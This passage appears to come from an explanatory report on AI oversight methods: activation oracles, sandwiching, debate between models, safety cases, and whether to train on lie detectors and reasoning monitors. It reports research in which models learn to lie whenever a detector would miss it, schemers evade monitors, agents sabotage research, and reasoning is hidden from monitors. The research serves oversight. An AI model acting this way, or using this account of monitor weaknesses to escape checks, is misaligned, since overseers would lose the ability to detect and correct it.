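A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the text was no more useful than always guessing the average activation. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score doesn't mean every sentence is true. As reconstruction improved during training, the share of false claims about the text the target model was reading stayed roughly constant. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for single claims were noisy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the second model only a weak check on individual claims. People can verify claims about the text but not claims about what the model was thinking, so nobody knows whether those are false as often.

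### Where the scores mislead

An oracle can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, point out that an oracle spends much of its training predicting nearby words. It may therefore reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. If so, the company could have given the text to an ordinary model instead.

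To test for this, they took 15 cases where an oracle had correctly explained why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. They changed the earlier reasoning so that the model reconsidered for a different reason, but left the words unchanged at the point where the oracle read the activations. The oracle gave the new reason in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword that appeared just before that point.

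In another test, a model worked on logic puzzles that were either complete or missing a vital fact. The researchers took some words from an attempt at a complete puzzle, inserted them into an attempt at the incomplete version, and gave the oracle the activations from those words in each attempt. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer for both attempts about whether information was missing.

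The oracle may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the activations. Jakkli and colleagues tested an oracle on Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive subjects. The oracle was built from a model in the same family, and it answered at least as well without any activations. Developers should therefore run every such test again without the activations, just as a drug trial includes a placebo.

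Vague answers cause a different problem, because they are hard for a grader to mark wrong. In one set of 77 tests, about half of the oracle's answers were generic, such as saying that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of many attempts at mathematics. More specific answers can be plainly wrong. When a model was considering how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle said the model was unsure how many fish were in a pond.

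*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) addressed some of these faults with better training questions. An AI model split another model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the words of the first. This and other changes raised the oracle's score on the researchers' new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance level. The researchers still describe the gains in capability as marginal and say that oracles often invent things.

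The choice of metric also matters. On one test for flattery, an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "no". But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when the model was flattering the user, so its AUROC was 0.83. Bauer and colleagues think this largely explains the poor results that Jakkli and colleagues reported. It can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUROC on their own flattery test and found at most about 0.60.

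Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly helps identify unreliable answers. On a secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct. However, only 19.4% of cases still had an answer, so the oracle gave a correct, usable answer in about 18% of all cases. The company could use such a filter to choose which leads to investigate, but not to declare a model safe, because a missing answer in the other 81% of cases isn't evidence either way.

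An oracle's starting model matters too. In *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…*, oracles trained from a model that already had the unwanted behaviour rarely identified it. Most earlier tests trained the oracle on a clean model and then applied it to an altered copy, but a company may have no clean version of its own model. The evidence is mixed, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also started from a misaligned model and their explanations revealed its hidden aim.

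### Using an explanation as a lead

The company doesn't have to trust an explanation if it leads to something that people can check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Explanations of its activations suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They could confirm the fault by reading the data, whether or not the explanations were entirely accurate.

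The value of such a lead depends on what else investigators have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. Explanations of the model's activations helped the auditor find the root cause of this behavior when it had no access to training data, and also when it could search all of the data. When it could search only the early training documents, which described the flaws, it did well by searching and the explanations added nothing. The explanations and the search of those documents were substitutes because both led to the same fact. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of these conditions.

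### Critique and debate over interpretations

Researchers have begun using critiques to improve feature descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent proposes an explanation, tests it against the feature's real activations, and uses criticism of the result to write a better explanation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes describe problems that don't exist.

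As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which models debate an interpretation before a weaker judge. Feature descriptions would be a good place to start because the judge could settle many disputes by running the network. Suppose one model claims that a feature represents "avoiding notice" and its opponent says "file deletion". The opponent could offer a passage in which someone openly deletes a file, and the judge could check whether the feature was active without understanding the rest of the network.

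This would work less well for the features that matter most in eliciting latent knowledge. To separate "true" from "what people believe", the debaters would need a true statement that people think is false. The judge would then have to know the statement was true, and a judge who relied on human opinion would get it wrong.

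## How scalable oversight and evaluation depend on each other

Researchers can tell whether debate helps a judge only if they know the right answer themselves. The same is true of critics and other forms of scalable oversight, so researchers need evaluation to show that these methods work. Evaluation also depends on scalable oversight, because someone has to grade what the model does, and an unaided grader may not be able to grade difficult work.

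### How a weak judge blurs an evaluation

Suppose the company compares two versions of its coding model on large changes that no automatic test can check. The old version puts a serious flaw in 10% of its changes and the new one in 5%. If a judge recognises a share s of the flawed changes and wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones, it will report a flaw rate of

sr + f(1 − r),

where r is the true rate. The difference it reports between the two versions is the true difference multiplied by s − f.

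With s = 50% and f = 5%, the judge reports rates of 9.5% and 7.25%, so it measures a 5-percentage-point improvement as only 2.25 points. If a critic's help raises s to 90%, the reported improvement is 4.25 points. A judge that flags flawed and sound changes equally often will report no improvement, however many changes the company tests. Extra test scenarios are therefore more useful with a better judge, which makes evaluation and oversight complements here.

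The company could correct the reported rates if it knew s and f. To estimate them, it has to give the judge some changes whose quality it already knows.

### Hiding the answer from the judge

Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model knows more about the task than a group of non-experts and less than a group of experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues set out the method and ran a first, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

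In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a model. They may use any oversight technique, but they can't ask a clinician or read the medical literature. Once the participants are satisfied with the advice, clinicians assess it and compare it with what the model produces under their own supervision. The researchers then improve the technique and try again, aiming for one that works the first time without the experts' verdict, since no expert will be available for work beyond human ability.

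In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers in place of experts, and participants could use the model only by chatting with it. One set of questions came from specialist exams, and the other was about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Participants with the model's help scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each task for outscoring the model unaided, because the design requires a model that does better than unaided participants.

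Improving on plain conversation with a model has proved harder. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which more structured help gave people no overall advantage over simply consulting an accurate model. Researchers have also applied sandwiching to tasks without a single right answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) takes as its non-experts users who can't fully specify the software they want, and measures success by how well the model's requirements document reflects their intentions.

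Sandwiching only works on tasks that somebody can already check. A company that relies on a sandwiching result for harder tasks assumes that the oversight technique will still work on them. It can test part of this assumption by developing a technique on easy problems and trying it on harder ones with known answers, but it can't run this test on problems nobody can solve.

### Early debate experiments

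In two experiments from 2022, people debated questions about long stories, but the debates didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later work found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 replaced them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then used models as both debaters and judges on nine tasks with known answers.

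"On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs" compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Debate did better on every task, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat. Debate clearly improved on judges answering alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks it had a small advantage or none.

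Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge accepted wrong answers as often as right ones. In debate, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Debate is therefore less likely than consultancy to reinforce wrong answers in training.

### When a critic makes the judge more accurate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, May 2026) examines debates in which neither side has to defend a view it rejects. A proposer answers a problem and argues for its answer. A critic, built on the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

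The researchers used 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whose answers must match a hidden grid exactly. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic couldn't help just by passing on text the judge hadn't seen.

They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. Each F1 score is high only if the judge finds most answers of that kind and is usually right when it says it has found one, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The last column of the table shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

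| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
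| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. On the programming problems with the two Qwen pairings, adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference for one judge and made the other worse.

The researchers think debate helps when two conditions are met. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. Five pairings are also a small sample for a general rule, and another AI model assessed whether the judges had checked the critics' claims.

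Two of the debates show the difference. In one, the proposer's program accepted an impossible input. Without a critic, the judge mostly reran the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When a critic explained why the input was impossible, the judge created a new test and confirmed the fault. In the other debate, the critic pointed out that the program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge mistakenly treated the program as having a special rule for zero and approved it with 99% confidence.

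The researchers then gave the debates from the first pairing to a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters.

| Judge | Macro-F1 in consultancy | Macro-F1 in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.805 | 0.837 |

The stronger judge adds 0.113 without a critic and only 0.004 with one, so by Edgeworth's test a critic and a stronger judge are substitutes on these problems. With simpler instructions, the weaker judge did better in consultancy, and debate's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With both the simpler instructions and the stronger judge, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant. If a judge is too weak to check a critic's claims, the two may instead be complements, because a better judge could make the critic useful.

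Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the grades in the successful pairings. For the first pairing, a single critique and a verdict cost about 2.1 US cents per problem, compared with 5.9 cents for a full debate, excluding the cost of the original answer. A company grading a large amount of work could therefore use one critique instead of a full debate. The experiment measured only the quality of the grades, however, so full debates might still be useful for training the debaters.

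### Auditing the critic first

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends an audit before anyone relies on debate for grading. A company would correctly label a small sample of the kind of work it wants to grade, then measure whether the critic beats the judge and check whether the judge tests the critic's claims. This evaluation of the oversight method is valuable because the result would change what the company does. In two of the five pairings of critic and judge, it would have saved the company from paying for a critic that didn't help.

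A small sample can reveal only large gains. With 120 puzzles, the estimated gain of 14.0 points for the Gemini pairing had a 95% confidence interval from 6.1 to 22.7, so a company could easily miss a gain of 3 points with a sample that size. The company would also have trouble labelling research plans or designs for large systems, where it most needs help with grading. Experts could label some of these, or the company could plant flaws in sound work, but the resulting sample might not contain the mistakes that the critic and the judge both tend to overlook.

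Wrong labels can make a good oversight method look harmful. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges approved 90% of the answers that failed the tests when they watched a debate, but 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to faults in the tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge agreed, so the judge's reasonable verdict counted as an error.

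The researchers then used the debates to look for more faults. AI reviewers read a transcript for every task and found a problem in 646 tasks, and after further review the researchers changed 768 tasks. Humans did little checking of the AI reviewers' judgements, but the AI reviewers independently found nine of ten faults that users had reported publicly. The oversight method therefore helped to repair the evaluation that had measured it wrongly.

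### Forecasting from a gap in capability

An audit shows whether oversight works with today's models. To estimate how it will work with stronger ones, Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between models' answers. They then had models play four oversight games against each other and fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

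p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A developer can also close a large capability gap in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the researchers multiplied the steps' probabilities of success and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall probability.

Debate's forecast success rate is 51.7% when the model is 400 Elo points above the first overseer in general ability. Under the Elo formula, users would prefer that model's answers to the overseer's about ten times in eleven. The debate forecast is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the game with backdoors in code, where random play almost never wins, the forecast is 10.0%.

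These figures depend on the assumptions that all the models lie on the fitted lines, that the lines don't level off, and that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. The researchers also told the models to deceive, and a model with its own hidden aim may behave differently. The forecasts are therefore better for comparing kinds of oversight than for deciding whether a release is safe. They do show that a company needs to keep measuring capability, because a judge that was good enough for one model may not be for the next.

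### What debate can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by UK AI Security Institute researchers, works out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It then sends out a research paper, and the company resets the data centre.

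The argument has four main claims.

| Claim | What debate contributes | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | The game and its rewards | Signs that training has converged, and evidence that the agent isn't avoiding winning strategies |
| An agent that plays well is mostly honest | A proof that false arguments don't win | Trials comparing human judges with known answers |
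| The agent stays honest in use | Debates about its actions, followed by retraining | Checks that retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy |
| A few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Repeated debates about the final paper | Security, limits on the agent's actions, and analysis of how it could do harm |

An agent might avoid a winning strategy because using it would lead training to reinforce it. For example, it could withhold a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable safeguard against this a major gap, and they strongly expect that closing it will require new white-box techniques. The claim about honesty has a different weakness, which is that a debater may present a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer form of debate will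 prevent this, but it relies on further assumptions.

The conclusion needs all four claims, so evidence for one complements evidence for the others. Suppose the claims are independent and better debate raises the probability of the second from 70% to 90%. If the other three each have a probability of 90%, the chance that all four hold rises by about 15 percentage points. If one of those three has a probability of only 50%, the chance rises by about 8 points. A developer could also offer a separate argument based on behavioural tests or the model's internals. That argument would be a partial substitute if either one were enough to support the conclusion.

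Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make the argument convincingly with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly, because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly addresses this criticism, since the company starts by restricting how it will use the agent and continues training it during that use.

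### Average error and rare catastrophes

Debate training is meant to limit how often the agent is wrong, which is enough only if a few errors can't do much harm. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and 0.1% of them, or ten, are bad. That is too few to sabotage a project if sabotage takes 100 bad actions, but the same error rate offers almost no protection if a single action can destroy every customer's backups.

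Buhl and colleagues express this condition using ρk, where ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the next retraining. A use is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If a bad code change costs at most £1,000 and the company retrains after every 100 changes, it can lose at most £100,000 before it corrects the model. If one change could cost £50 million, even retraining after every change wouldn't help, because the damage would come before the correction.

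A low error rate also doesn't show which errors remain. A scheming agent could misbehave only in cases where the judge would miss it. The sketch therefore assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. In high-stakes uses, the claims about continued honesty and tolerable errors both fail. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes them, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

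Behavioural evaluation can cover some of this gap by repeating a rare, dangerous situation many times in a setting where it does no harm. The company can give the agent a thousand chances to delete backups in a sandbox, even if such a chance would arise only once a year in real use. Some of the gap remains because the agent may recognise the sandbox or misbehave too rarely for the tests to catch.

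### If a judge could assess every output

Even with a good enough judge, the company may need tests before release, depending on what the judge's verdict can still prevent. Suppose an unsafe coding model plants a backdoor in one of every 10,000 changes, and customers will ask it for a million changes. The company first tests it on 20,000 changes, has the judge grade them, and cancels the release if the judge finds a backdoor. For simplicity, suppose the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

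| Share of backdoors the judge recognises | Chance that testing stops the release | Backdoors testing prevents if the judge also blocks changes in use | Backdoors testing prevents if nobody blocks changes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 32 | 63 |
| 99% | 86% | 0.9 | 86 |

If the judge sees every change before it takes effect and can block it, a better judge makes testing less valuable, so the two methods are substitutes. With a perfect judge, testing would prevent no additional backdoors. The methods are complements if the judge only grades the tests, or sees real changes too late to stop the harm, because a better judge then makes testing more valuable. Many companies would fall between these cases, because holding every action for review takes time and money.

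A judge that blocks every faulty output could still miss harm that no single output reveals. For example, an agent might write a series of accurate papers that together steer a research team away from a useful line of work. Tests that follow an agent through a long project could detect this more easily than separate reviews of each paper.

The debates can also influence people. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can pursue another aim while the judge still reaches the right verdict. There are often several ways to win, and the debater can choose one that also tells the judge something unrelated to the question. In the paper's model, small biases in the debater's claims don't change the outcome, but the extra information they carry can add up over many rounds. The paper proposes checking for consistent bias across rounds,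 which narrows this opportunity but gives the judge more work. The result comes from a formal model, so it doesn't show how often real debaters would do this.

The company would also have to show that its judge is reliable before letting it replace other tests. To be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 1% of backdoors, the company would need to plant about 300, and the judge would have to catch them all. The planted backdoors would have to resemble those the coding model might write, including any the company's engineers wouldn't think of.

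## When training on a detector weakens it as a test

Judges and probes are detectors, tools that flag an output or a model as unsafe. A company with a good detector will be tempted to use it in both training and testing. Training on the detector can make the model safer. The detector also helps show whether the model is safe if the company holds it out, meaning it keeps the detector out of training and model selection. Training on a detector can make it a worse check, so the company may have to choose between the two uses.

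### Why a pass comes to mean less

Suppose the company adds its probe for concealment to the reward, so the coding model loses points whenever the probe detects concealment in its activations. Training could then teach the model to report faults openly, or to keep concealing them without triggering the probe. Both behaviours get the same score from the probe, so this part of the reward doesn't favour honesty. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

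Bayes' rule gives the effect on the final test. If safe models pass 90% of the time and the probe's miss rate is m,

odds that a passing model is unsafe = odds before the test × m / 0.9.

In the release example, the chance that the model is unsafe is 20% before testing. With a miss rate of 0.1, a pass lowers the chance to 2.7%. If training on the probe raises the miss rate to 0.5, a pass lowers it only to 12.2%, which is above the 10% limit for release, so the value of the test falls from 0.54 to zero. A company that measured the miss rate only before training might not notice the change, because the test would look the same.

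This calculation assumes that training on the probe leaves the chance of an unsafe model at 20%, but the training should also make some models honest, which would lower that chance. The miss rate rises by a factor of five, so for a passing model to be as likely to be safe as before, the odds of an unsafe model have to fall by the same factor. That means the chance has to fall from 20% to about 4.8%.

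### Interpretability as the test set

Machine learning researchers usually fit a model to a training set and measure it on a separate test set. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei writes that interpretability "should function like the test set for model alignment". He compares both scalable oversight and training on ratings from people or AI systems to the training set. Because training might encourage a model to appear aligned without being so, he wants a check that is independent of training.

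He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant about training production models on interpretability results. He also warns against consulting those results too often during one training run. Each time developers adjust training in response to the results, a little information about the test leaks into the training process, though much more slowly than if they trained on the results directly.

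### Training, selecting and reporting

Suppose the company keeps the probe out of the reward but uses it to test each finished model, discards any that fail and tries another training method. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that this differs from training on the probe in kind, not just in degree.

In MacDermott's example, a developer has a list of training ideas that produce a misaligned model 90% of the time. Its test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but is easy to circumvent. If the developer trains on the test, MacDermott expects almost every model to pass and the chance that a passing model is aligned to stay at about 10%, though this is an intuition about how training would behave. If the developer instead picks ideas at random until a model passes, the assumptions imply a 50% chance that the model is aligned,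 because aligned models that pass and misaligned models that pass are equally common. The drawback is that the developer would have to train between five and six models on average.

MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker to give money to. Asking passers-by to translate a phrase works well unless you put the phrase on a poster beforehand, because then anyone can look it up.

One reader objected that the training ideas would probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a fault in the company's data makes every version of its model unsafe, and otherwise every version is safe. The probe has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and its errors on different versions are independent. If the first version passes, the chance that it is unsafe is 2.7%. If the first fails and the second passes, the results cancel out and the chance is 20% again. After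 two failures and a pass, it is 69%. A company that kept trying after failures until a version passed, and then quoted 2.7%, would badly understate the risk.

The company could also run the probe once, at the end, and only report the result. This changes neither the model nor the probe's miss rate, so a pass is no weaker as evidence. But if managers hold back a model because of the report and ask the engineers for another one, the company is using the probe to select models.

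### An experiment with lie detectors

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces a set of about 65,000 examples to study when training on a detector produces honesty. Each example contains background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

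The researchers imagined a developer with a few expensive labellers who recognise lies and many cheap ones who prefer lies they don't notice. They trained a probe on reliable labels for 5% of the examples, then used it to help simulated labellers with the rest. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The highest-scoring strategy was therefore to lie whenever the detector would miss it.

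They then trained models, mostly Llama 3.1 8B, in two ways. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that a reward model scores highest. With DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of writing its own. The table gives results for three of these models.

| Training method | Detector's miss rate before training | Trained model's answers that were lies |
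|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5% | 8% |
| GRPO | 43% | 93% |
| DPO | 18% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detector missed more than about a quarter of them. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO gives a model less chance to learn what the detector misses, because the model gets no feedback on its own answers.

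A penalty for moving away from a reference model also reduced lying. With a detector that missed about 30% of lies, the lying rate under GRPO was close to zero with a strong penalty but reached about 90% with a weak one. When the detector missed only about 10%, the penalty mattered much less.

When the model lied 93% of the time, almost all its answers passed the detector at the threshold used in training. The detector had previously missed 43% of lies, and now it missed nearly all of them. It was still of some use, because many of the lies scored higher than truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught some of those lies but raised more false alarms.

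The experiment used one dataset, simulated labellers and models that their developers had already trained to be honest. Its rewards also favoured undetected lies by design, and real rewards may do so less often. Cundy and Gleave don't know whether the results would hold for much larger models. Probes tend to be more accurate on larger models, but those models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. Cundy and Gleave advise developers who train with a lie detector to use one that catches more than 90% of lies, prefer methods like DPO, keep the model close to a trusted honest one, and hold other monitoring in reserve.

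### Pressure on written reasoning

The same conflict applies to monitors that read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that models could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving if training directly penalised bad thoughts in their reasoning. OpenAI therefore did not directly reward or penalise the reasoning of those two models, so that other developers could monitor it.

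Developers can break such a rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for this. OpenAI found that it had let some graders see models' reasoning during training. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found that this caused no clear loss in how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning (monitorability). OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims not to grade reasoning.

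Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes this as moderately strong evidence against serious damage. Showing graders the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training without the mistake for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but doesn't show that heavier or more direct pressure would be safe.

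Written reasoning can also become less informative for other reasons. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from adversarial tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and says the results underline the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

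Astra doesn't prove that training against a monitor has spoiled the monitor, because models may become harder to monitor for other reasons. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, gives several, including rewards for shorter reasoning, larger models relying less on written reasoning, and new architectures. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared the precedent this sets more than its effect on Astra itself.

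The company can use either written reasoning or activations to find out why its model made a change, so the two are partial substitutes. When the written reasoning becomes less informative, for whatever reason, a probe that the company has kept out of training becomes more useful.

### Evaluations that leak into training

Behavioural evaluations lose their independence when their questions or answers end up in the training data. Cundy and Gleave mention that researchers later attributed GPT-3's high score on LAMBADA, a language test, to test data in its training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a test and has also memorised a random fifth of all the answers. It will score 68%, and no one will be able to tell from the score alone that the extra eight points come from memorisation.

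A test of dangerous capabilities that leaks into the training data makes a model look more capable than it is, which may lead the company to take unnecessary precautions, while a leaked safety test can make an unsafe model look safe. Even without exact copies of the tests in its training data, a model might learn to behave well only in situations that resemble them. Redwood Research warns that training on honeypots, or on examples that look like them, could also increase evaluation awareness.

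The company can check for leaks by writing new scenarios after it finishes collecting training data. If the model does much better on the old scenarios than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked.

Training on material from evaluations can still be worthwhile. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures it observed into adversarial evaluations. It found that better performance on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, which gave OpenAI a check separate from the evaluation scores.

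### When a detector is worth more in training

The main argument for training on a detector is that the company wants a safe model, and an accurate test alone doesn't produce one. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on the detector affects both terms in Bayes' rule, the prior odds that the model is safe and the strength of the evidence from passing the test. Training on the detector is better if it improves the prior odds by more than it weakens that evidence.

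Suppose that, in the release example, training on the probe cuts the chance of an unsafe model from 20% to 5% and raises the probe's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.5. The table gives the expected payoff for each way of using the company's detectors.

| Use | Chance of an unsafe model before the final test | Miss rate in the final test | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test only | 20% | 0.1 | 0.54 |
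| Training only | 5% | No test | 0.50 |
| The same probe for both | 5% | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| The probe for training and an unaffected detector for the test | 5% | 0.1 | 0.81 |

Using the probe for both training and testing is better than keeping it only for the final test. But if training cut the chance only to 10%, the payoff from both uses would be 0.36, and the company should keep the probe for the final test. The two options break even at 6.7%. This is higher than the earlier 4.8% because the payoff also counts the extra safe models the company can release. In the table, training and testing are substitutes even with separate detectors, because their combined payoff of 0.81 is less than the sum of their individual payoffs, 0.54 + 0.50.

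The reply to MacDermott adds that a held-out test is less useful to a developer that can't afford to discard a failed model. A developer with money for only one training run may care more about the odds that the run succeeds. A cheaper option is to test training methods on experimental runs and keep the methods that work. The reply also suggests that a detector might be more useful early in training, when a model's values may still be easy to change and the model may be too weak to fool the detector.

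*When should we train against a scheming monitor* describes a less favourable case. Suppose 80% of possible models are aligned, 15% are schemers the monitor would catch, and 5% are schemers it would miss. If training removes only the models the monitor would catch, the share of undetectable schemers rises from 5% to 5.9%. A company that used the monitor only as a test would have held back the 15% it caught. The result could change if training also made some of the undetectable schemers safe.

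Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, makes a broader case for studying this kind of training. Developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently. Internals might also help developers specify things that are hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew it was in training. Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the question, argues in *Intentional design* that interpretability could let developers steer training as it happens.

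Nanda also questions how much a developer would give up by training on a detector. He doesn't yet trust any lie detector, and he regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards as experimental. This is a good reason not to overvalue today's probes as held-out checks, but a weaker reason to train on them. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the detectors that missed the most lies also did the most harm in training. Redwood Research similarly expects more robust detectors to be more useful for training.

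### Dividing detectors between the two uses

A company with several detectors can train on some and reserve the others, but the payoff of 0.81 assumes that training leaves the reserved detector unaffected. *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026), a small study from Aether Research, tested this assumption by training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming tasks, with a penalty based on one detector, and measuring how well other detectors still worked. Training against one detector sometimes weakened others held out of training. The study covered only one model and one kind of task, and its individual estimates are uncertain.

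If training raised the reserved detector's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.3, the payoff in the example would fall from 0.81 to 0.72. The company should therefore reserve a detector that is unlikely to share the training detector's mistakes. It might train on critics that read code and reserve a probe, as long as it didn't use the critics' verdicts to label the probe's examples. The Aether study advises developers to have evidence or a theoretical reason to believe that a held-out detector will keep working.

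Whether the company keeps the probe fixed during training may also matter. Nanda thinks that after training on a fixed probe, developers could probably build a new one that works. He worries more about updating the probe throughout training, because the model might no longer have any internal representation that a probe can easily read.

### Evidence that would decide

Researchers could compare the two uses by training two groups of models that differ only in whether the reward includes the detector. They would need a separate way to tell which models are unsafe, such as questions with known answers. They could then measure how much training on the detector reduces the share of unsafe models, and how much it raises the miss rates of that detector and of the reserved detectors. They should also repeat the comparison with weaker and stronger detectors, since Cundy and Gleave's results changed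 abruptly with the detector's accuracy.

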